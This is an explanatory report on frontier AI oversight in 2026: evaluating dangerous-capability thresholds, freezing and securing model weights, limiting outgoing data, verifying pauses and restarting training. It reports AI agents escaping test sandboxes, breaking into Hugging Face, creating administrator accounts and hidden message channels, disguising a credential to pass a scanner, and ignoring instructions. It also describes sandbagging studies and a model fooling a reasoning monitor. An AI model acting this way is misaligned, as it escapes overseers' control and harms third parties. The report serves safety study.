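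Refusals alone can put a model's score far below its ability. On OpenAI's 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. The Wilson interval around that score runs from 51% to 74%, so a developer relying only on the interval would have ruled out a crossing on this test. But Astra had refused many of the questions or avoided answering them fully. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%, which is an upper limit because Astra might have got some of them wrong. Testing a version of the model without refusals measures ability more directly, and OpenAI did this for its tests of Critical biological ability.

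A model may also need more time than the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of raising the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Scores on a software-repair test and a medical test rose by only 0.3 points. The mathematics result comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models, but the hacking result applies directly to decisions about cyber thresholds. The researchers also found that tests with a fixed limit can understate ability more as models advance.

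Their method can help testers decide when a retest has gone on long enough. It compares the score at the token limit with the score at half that limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in the token limit, if the trend continued. McFadyen and colleagues call growth of less than 1 point weak. If a model scores 52% with 25 million tokens and 55% with 50 million, growth is about 10 points, and the testers should raise the limit again. Weak growth doesn't prove that the model has reached its best score, because better tools or a different way of working might still raise it.

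A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify those models. After 160 person-hours of studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

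Training was much better at restoring the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct example from the test in question brought every sandbagging model back to full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the team struggled to tell them apart. That difficulty matters less for a threshold decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, and a thief could give it the same training. The example has to come from the right kind of task, because training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging created with a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. Each copy trained to restore the ability is also another derivative model for the developer to secure.

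To test whether Astra could sandbag, OpenAI told it to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment tested whether Astra can sandbag when told to, and is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

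Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was under evaluation in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Recognising a test of ability does not by itself lower a model's score, but a model would need to recognise such tests to hide an ability specifically during them.

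Better elicitation doesn't help if nobody has thought to test for an ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities to appear as models improve. He said OpenAI does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

### How tests raise a false alarm

A model can score high because the test leaks information about the answers. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without revealing how many were correct. Some unfinished checkpoints worked out that only one was correct, because the name of a setting in the test environment included the words "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and retired the test partly for this reason. Before accepting that a model has crossed a threshold, testers should check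 how it reached its answers.

Tests can also become too easy as models improve. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for High biological ability, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may no longer distinguish between current models. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. A developer that keeps using such tests can never rule out a crossing, and will raise an alarm for every new model. Staff may then stop taking the alarms seriously, so a developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing has to keep replacing its tests with harder ones.

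### The Astra determination

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number, so no test score can settle whether a model meets it. Experts have to judge how many systems count as "many" and which of them are well defended.

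On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, but does not name the people who decided. Although testing was still under way, OpenAI began to tighten isolation and better protect the weights, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI also told the US government it planned to delay the release.

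By 1 September, OpenAI had enough further evidence, some of it from benchmarks, to state that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another published flaw from memory instead, so the perfect score might have been partly due to memory. OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

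Experts also had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so the success might have been a false alarm. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

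The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions require hardened targets. The two companies may have used different targets or different standards for "hardened", but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations.

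The published evidence that Astra can break into "many" such systems is therefore weaker than OpenAI's confident wording implies. Treating the model as Critical was still reasonable, because OpenAI's experts saw it succeed twice and missing a real crossing would do much more harm than a false alarm.

The confirmation came 25 days after the first finding. By then, OpenAI had already made the main change in how it handled Astra. On 7 August, it extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, and by 18 August it required its strictest security for all work with the model. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have run the additional tests without those precautions.

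## Freezing the weights under tighter security

OpenAI never fully froze Astra in August 2026. About two weeks earlier, however, it had stopped all training and use of another model, which was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It also locked away that model's weights, although finding every copy took several days.

### The steps of a freeze

Engineers can halt a run quickly, but they may need days to secure everything it has produced. A full freeze has seven steps:

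1. List every copy of the weights and every derivative model, with its location and the people and programs that can read it.
2. Stop all training and use of everything on the list, and block new jobs from loading those files.
3. Copy the checkpoints to restricted storage, and check that the copies are complete.
4. Remove the originals, including backups and anything still in the memory of working machines.
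5. Encrypt the stored files with new keys.
6. Cut the number of people with access to the few who need it.
7. Log every read of the files, in a place where those people cannot edit the log.

Engineers should immediately stop the copies they know about, and stop others as they find them. To list all the copies, they can compare the training program's record of saved checkpoints, a scan of all storage for files of about the right size, and the record of jobs that have loaded the weights.

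Hashes also help engineers find copies of the weights. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash whatever their names. But a copy that someone has compressed or trained further has a different hash, so engineers also have to ask which teams received the weights and what they did with them.

A nearly complete list of the weights to secure gives little protection. Suppose checkpoints 31 to 40 of the imaginary trillion-parameter model are each stored in two places, and teams have trained three derivative models from checkpoint 40. That makes 23 sets of weights. If the developer secures 22 of them and forgets a derivative on a researcher's machine, a thief can still get a model about as capable as checkpoint 40.

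Copying has to finish before anyone removes the originals, because the developer could lose part of the run if a copy is damaged. Copying all forty full checkpoints, 560 TB in total, takes about 12 hours at 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second and more than five days at 10.

Storage systems often encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt that key with a master key. Replacing only the master key is quick, but anyone who already has the file's key can still read the file. After a break-in, engineers should therefore re-encrypt the files with new keys. This doesn't protect a copy that a thief has already taken along with its key. The developer also needs a well-protected backup of the new keys, because losing the only set would amount to deleting the model.

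Experts disagree about how few people should have access to the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified, because it slows research. That objection is much weaker for a frozen model, since nobody needs it for daily work. The main exception is retesting, which needs only one working copy, so the other checkpoints can stay locked away.

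### OpenAI's lock-down in July 2026

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents (models that use software tools to do tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for help with the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal research model never meant for release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

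OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it linked the activity to the break-in and began to contain it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the internal model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had missed.

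OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this "quarantining" the weights. These restrictions did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could still use with its normal safeguards.

OpenAI knew the model was dangerous and had every reason to be thorough, yet it didn't shut down the missed checkpoint until ten days after the first alert, four days after it had stopped all training and inference. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests that it was easy to miss because few people or programs were using it. A search that starts with activity will find the busy copies first and may never find an idle one, which would be just as useful to a thief.

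A developer that wants a complete list of saved weights in an emergency has to keep one from the start of the run. Each time a program saves a set of weights, it can record the file's hash, its location and the model it came from. Engineers would then begin a freeze with an up-to-date list, and could use scans and interviews to look for anything missing.

OpenAI has since made the second step faster. The Chinese news site IT Home reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that a system called Control Room can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. Because OpenAI built it into the shared inference system, research teams do not need their own off switch. Control Room should also stop a forgotten checkpoint running on that system, but it cannot stop a copy running elsewhere, and it does not secure any files.

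The July case also shows that engineers may have to clean up what a model leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. After an incident like this, the inventory should include accounts, passwords and stored messages as well as weights.

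OpenAI acknowledges that some of the warning signs should have triggered an earlier response. One of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Tests resumed on 7 July after an outage and a first round of repairs. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A developer should settle these rules before an emergency and ensure that someone with the power to stop a run is on duty at all hours.

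### RAND's five security levels

Restricted storage can mean anything from a password to a guarded vault. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which many people in the field now use. Each level is defined by the attackers it should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures for the weights |
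|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, with all copies tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated machines, and approval by several people for sensitive access |
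| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to break-ins, and found real examples of most of them. One is to steal a less secure copy, which works however well the other copies are protected. RAND therefore asks companies to move all copies to a few monitored systems, starting at SL2. The higher levels also require independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

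Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Outsiders can't tell which level a company has reached because companies do not state it publicly, according to *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The talk also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. That practice does not meet even SL2. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) calls security at AI companies "lacking, to put it mildly".

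Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 Security Standard fell short of RAND's SL3 because it did not require protection against insiders with access to the weights. The company may have done more in practice than it promised.

SL5 was still a goal in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force behind the standard, which includes engineers from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It warns that some parts, such as suitable buildings and chips with the right security features, take years to prepare. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the scale, calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

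A developer that has just found a crossing can't wait until 2028. But many of the hardest requirements apply to data centres where the model is running, with thousands of chips and a constant flow of data. A frozen checkpoint needs neither, so the developer can keep it on encrypted disks in a guarded room with no network connection, and open the room only when two authorised people are present. A company could arrange this in days, and it would remove most routes for a remote attack, though it would fall short of SL5, which also requires extensive vetting of staff and suppliers. Retesting the model means running it on chips again, which brings back some of the risk and is another reason to limit retesting to one copy.

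The security levels will also become harder to maintain. Nevo points out that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. A criminal group with a capable model might be able to do what only a state-sponsored group could do in 2024. The longer a freeze lasts, the more the developer has to improve security to keep out the same attackers.

### Limits on outgoing data

A set of weights is large, and most of what a model produces is small. A developer can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the place where it keeps the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who has taken over the software still cannot send data any faster. The time an attacker needs is:

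time = size of the file in bits / outgoing rate in bits per second

The imaginary model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

A careful thief would first shrink the file to 0.5 TB by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually causes a modest loss of ability.

| Outgoing limit | Compressed weights, 0.5 TB | Weights, 2 TB | Full training state, 14 TB |
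|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 18.5 days | 130 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

How low the limit must be depends on how quickly the developer would notice a theft. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt test system on 8 July 2026, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. The agents were not trying to steal weights, but those 11 days indicate how long an intrusion can go undetected. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief could have taken about 1.2 TB in that time, which is less than the full 2 TB but more than twice the size of the compressed file. To keep the compressed weights safe for 90 days, the developer would need a limit of about 0.5 Mbit/s.

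The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The second group has a point about a model in training or on sale. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. They also note that it might make training across several sites impractical, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. These problems matter little for a frozen model, which has no outputs, so the developer can set the limit close to zero or remove the connection.

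The network limit has to cover the total across all connections, because an attacker could send part of the weights through each. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, so the developer also has to control what people carry in and out. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans devices near the storage, and its SL5 benchmark requires supervision for everyone who enters.

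### What a freeze leaves open

Theft is still possible during a freeze, and insiders account for a larger share of the risk as the developer closes off remote attacks. Transformer raises the possibility that an employee with privileged access could use a company's own AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. Authorising fewer people reduces the number of potential thieves but makes those who remain more attractive targets for bribery or extortion. The developer should therefore require two people for every access, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for critical operations.

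A freeze also does not protect what the staff have learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that, unlike weights, knowledge of how to build a model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. The report lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. A rival that learned the training recipe, and had the data and computing power, could produce a similar model without access to the frozen one. The developer's own teams could do the same by accident if they started another run with the same recipe during the freeze.

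Freezing becomes less valuable as other developers catch up. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anybody can download, to soon reach abilities comparable to those in the July incident. Once that happens, a thief gains little from the frozen weights, so keeping them locked away protects the public much less. A developer under commercial pressure can easily make this argument too early, when no comparable model is available and the frozen weights are still worth stealing.

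Pressure to reopen the model begins almost immediately, because customers, investors and researchers are waiting for it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It said its safety work during this period came at significant cost and delayed its research. A company that has not written down its conditions for reopening will find this pressure hard to resist. It helps if the person who approves the reopening is not responsible for the release date.

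A model keeps the same abilities and tendencies while it is frozen, so all the benefit of a freeze comes from what people do in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its two-week pause. Staff strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them, and expanded the monitoring of models. The wider programme of repairs also reduced standing privileges (access that people or programs hold permanently) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

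Some of this work took much longer than two weeks, and many Astra workloads had to wait for it. By 18 November, OpenAI had settled on training its most capable models in groups of computers entirely cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these systems. A developer planning a freeze should expect it to last as long as the repairs, which may be months.

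### Checking from outside that a run stays stopped

Almost everything known about the July lock-down comes from OpenAI. The company brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings of its investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately studied how the models had behaved. But outsiders cannot confirm from published evidence that the weights are still locked away.

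An outside body would have to check that nobody has used the stored model and that nobody is training a copy of it elsewhere. The first check is fairly easy. When the freeze begins, the developer can give that body a hash of each stored file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it will no longer match the file if anybody changes even one weight.

Someone could read or copy the file without changing its hash, so the outside body also needs the access log. If the developer keeps that log itself, it could edit the entries. To make edits detectable, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, and the developer can send the latest hash to the outside body every day. If an old entry is later changed, the log will no longer match the hashes already sent. But the outside body still has to trust the system that writes the entries. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware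 protection of monitoring logs, which makes it harder for someone who controls the software to interfere with them.

The developer could also split the encryption key between itself and the outside body, so that opening the files requires both parts. The outside body would then know about every attempt to open them. This is probably the strongest check on the stored files, but it works only if the company has no other copy of the key or the weights.

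Confirming that nobody is training a copy is much harder. One method is for the developer to report what all its chips have been doing and for inspectors to compare this with records of electricity use, job schedules and purchases. But records that look almost complete could still conceal a great deal of training. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and that its records account for 98% of their time. The other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could carry out about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this is enough to train the imaginary trillion-parameter model on about 350 billion more tokens.

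Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential paper on verifying limits on training. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of every training run to prove which run each snapshot came from. Inspectors would investigate any snapshot that matched no declared run, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

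Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a share f of all chip time, and inspectors check k snapshots taken at random, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a secret run uses 2,000 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors need 149 snapshots for a 95% chance of detecting it. If it uses 100 chips, they need nearly 3,000. These figures assume that every snapshot is genuine and that inspectors can always recognise an undeclared run. The difficulty of detecting small runs is a serious weakness for verifying a freeze, because a developer can add considerable ability to an existing model with far less computing power than it took to train it. The scheme also requires changes to the software built into the chips, and would miss any chips that inspectors don't know about.

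*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent approaches to verification. Some rely on security features in the chips or on separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper concluded that governments could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or properly tested. Checks on a developer that freezes a model today therefore depend mainly on logs, accounts, inspectors and staff willing to speak up.

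Inspectors can visit storage rooms, compare the records with the machines and interview the engineers who ran the training. Interviews are valuable because a secret run would probably need several people, any of whom might report it. But inspectors usually start from the company's own list of copies. If they had visited OpenAI on 26 July 2026 and checked every copy it then knew about, they could have confirmed in good faith that the whole family was shut down, yet the missed checkpoint turned up three days later. Inspectors therefore need to be able to search storage themselves.

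Inspectors also need authority. In a separate study of how governments enforce security standards in high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four foundations of a working system: capable institutions, clear security requirements, verification that companies comply, and means of enforcement. A freeze at an American AI company currently has little of this support, so in most cases inspectors could enter only if the company invited them and would have to leave when it asked.

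## Resuming once safeguards have been upgraded

Resuming training brings back most of the risk that the freeze removed, and may make the model more capable. Safeguards that are strong enough for the frozen model may therefore be too weak for the model the run produces. If the developer restarts the imaginary trillion-parameter model from checkpoint 40 and plans to train it to checkpoint 60, the developer has to prepare for a model that nobody has tested yet.

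OpenAI and Anthropic both halted and restarted training in 2026. Their experience suggests five conditions for a restart:

1. The developer has named the safeguards that the crossing calls for, put them in place, and had people or other models try to defeat them.
2. Small runs come first, with a limit on how far training may go before the next round of tests.
3. There is evidence that the model keeps to its limits, and the evidence comes from the model that will continue training.
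4. The person who approves the restart is free to refuse it.
5. The developer has written down what will stop the run again, and the stop is automatic where possible.

### A restart that failed within a day

The Hugging Face break-in followed a restart that met few of these conditions. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, after an outage and a first round of repairs, and its agents regained internet access on 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI has not named.

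The repairs left at least one way for the agents to escape. Because they escaped within a day, a short, closely monitored trial would probably have exposed the problem before they did any damage. But OpenAI then focused its monitoring on employees' use of its best models and on its largest RL runs, and did not monitor every test that involved tools. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, which left OpenAI's most dangerous tests less protected than ordinary customer use. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, and believes they would have. When testers remove a model's refusals, they have to compensate with isolation and monitoring.

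OpenAI had handled another restart more carefully earlier in the year, as it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had begun to use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, although the task's own instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

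OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

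A replay is a good test because the failures are real and the developer already has the records. But it covers only known failures, and OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the same action each time. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. What the model tried to do was more serious than the rating suggests.

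OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access. On the same day, it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Both statements can be true, because the first concerned staff use of a particular model and the break-in happened during cybersecurity tests. Evidence that supports restarting one activity is only weak evidence for restarting another, even within the same company.

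### The pauses of August 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each type of job before letting it resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.

After that pause, OpenAI went ahead with smaller runs under stricter controls to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It kept its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

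Starting with a small run makes sense because faults in monitoring or isolation often show up early, when the model has had few chances to exploit them. But a small run can't reveal behaviour that appears only after much more training. For the imaginary model, the developer might allow training from checkpoint 40 to checkpoint 42, repeat all the tests, and lengthen the next stage only if the results are good. OpenAI has described the order of its restarts but not what results it required from a small run before starting the large one.

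Anthropic paused some of its training in the same period. In a post on 31 August, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the simulated computer on which the model attempts them. A Hindustan Times report on the company's stock-market filing mentions a month-long training pause, which is probably the same one. Pausing only some environments disrupts training less than stopping the whole run, because the model can keep learning from tasks that need no network or powerful tools. But the model can still become more capable in the meantime, so this works only if the danger comes mainly from what the model can reach during training.

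### How good the evidence for restarting was

OpenAI's published case for its August restart begins with monitoring. The company now requires it for all RL training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the model's attempts at its tasks use 10,000 chips, monitoring takes the equivalent of about 2,000 more.

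The figure shows that OpenAI devotes substantial resources to monitoring, but not how many dangerous actions the system catches. To measure that, a developer has to plant many kinds of violations and count how many trigger an alert. OpenAI's replay of the July attack tested only one kind.

A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alerts. OpenAI's rule is that teams pause an activity unless they can dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. This is a sound default because teams pause when they are unsure, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between detecting the activity and sending the alert, so an hour may pass before anyone pauses the run. An hour's delay would not have mattered in July, when the agents needed more than 30 hours to get from their test environment into Hugging Face, but a more capable model might need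 much less time.

The rule also works only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at tasks each day and the monitor wrongly raises a top-priority alert on one in 100,000. The teams then have ten false alarms a day to investigate, which is manageable. At one in 10,000, they have 100 a day, or about one every 14 minutes. They would either pause the run constantly or make the monitor less sensitive. Outsiders therefore need to know both the false-alarm rate and the time limit to judge whether the rule can work.

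OpenAI also had to show that the model itself had become less likely to break out. It used the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face incident to build "honeypots", which give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer after it refused one of Astra's actions.

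The difference between the two models is large and encouraging, and it says something about the models themselves, because the safeguards were only observing and did not step in. But a result of zero has to be read together with the number of tests. When a model misbehaves in none of n tests, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is:

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

| Tests without a single violation | Highest rate still consistent with the result | Possible violations in a million attempts |
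|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 71,000 |
| 200 | 1.9% | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 3,800 |

The true rate may be far lower. But an RL run can involve millions of attempts, so even 1,000 clean tests could not show that a model will never try to escape during training.

The interval is also valid only if the tests resemble the situations the model will face in training. OpenAI modelled the honeypots on a failure it had already seen, and it had since trained Astra to respect restrictions of this kind. In the AISI exercises, Astra attacked outside targets far more often when its instructions did not mention the internet than when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra seems much better at obeying stated rules than at inferring unstated ones, and developers can't state every rule in advance.

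The tests also did not cover the models that the restarted run would produce. A month later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. It isn't clear whether this model came from the run that restarted on 28 August. Either way, good behaviour in one version did not carry over to the next, so a developer has to repeat the tests throughout a run.

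### The September pause and its date

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already removed live internet access from this kind of training and replaced it with an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages in which models could practise browsing and using applications. But it had kept some connections for measurements, logs and logins, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

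Reports disagree about when the model escaped. NDTV, in a news agency story, gives the date as 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a longer OpenAI post from the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, according to which training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, so the earlier date is almost certainly an error.

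During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents, built on its best hacking models, try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave them some form of internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one, and found hidden ways to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from each other. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and informed the makers of the affected software.

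The Tribune reports that OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. Even an attack exercise that finds flaws can't prove that none remain. Its value also declines as training goes on, because the run is meant to produce a model stronger than those that tested the safeguards. OpenAI has therefore reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own systems.

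The September case nonetheless turned out much better than the July one, in which the agents went undetected for 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI says that its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, detected the escape. The company stopped its most advanced training soon afterwards.

Since 1 October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet, and on 18 November it still considered this the responsible approach. Agents use browsers and other tools inside the closed environment and can communicate only with other authorised agents. The company says that training and most tests don't need the live internet. It intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*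 notes that OpenAI has not described those improvements. Without a stated condition, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later reconnects its models because safeguards have improved or because of commercial pressure.

Offline training also postpones part of the problem, because a model trained only on stored pages will first interact with real websites when employees or customers use it. The developer will have little evidence beforehand of how it behaves on them, which makes the safety review before internal use more important.

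The main pauses of 2026 were:

| Developer | What stopped | Reason | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to a long-running model | It worked around its restrictions | Limited access, some weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests | Outage and repairs | 7 July; agents were online again from 8 July |
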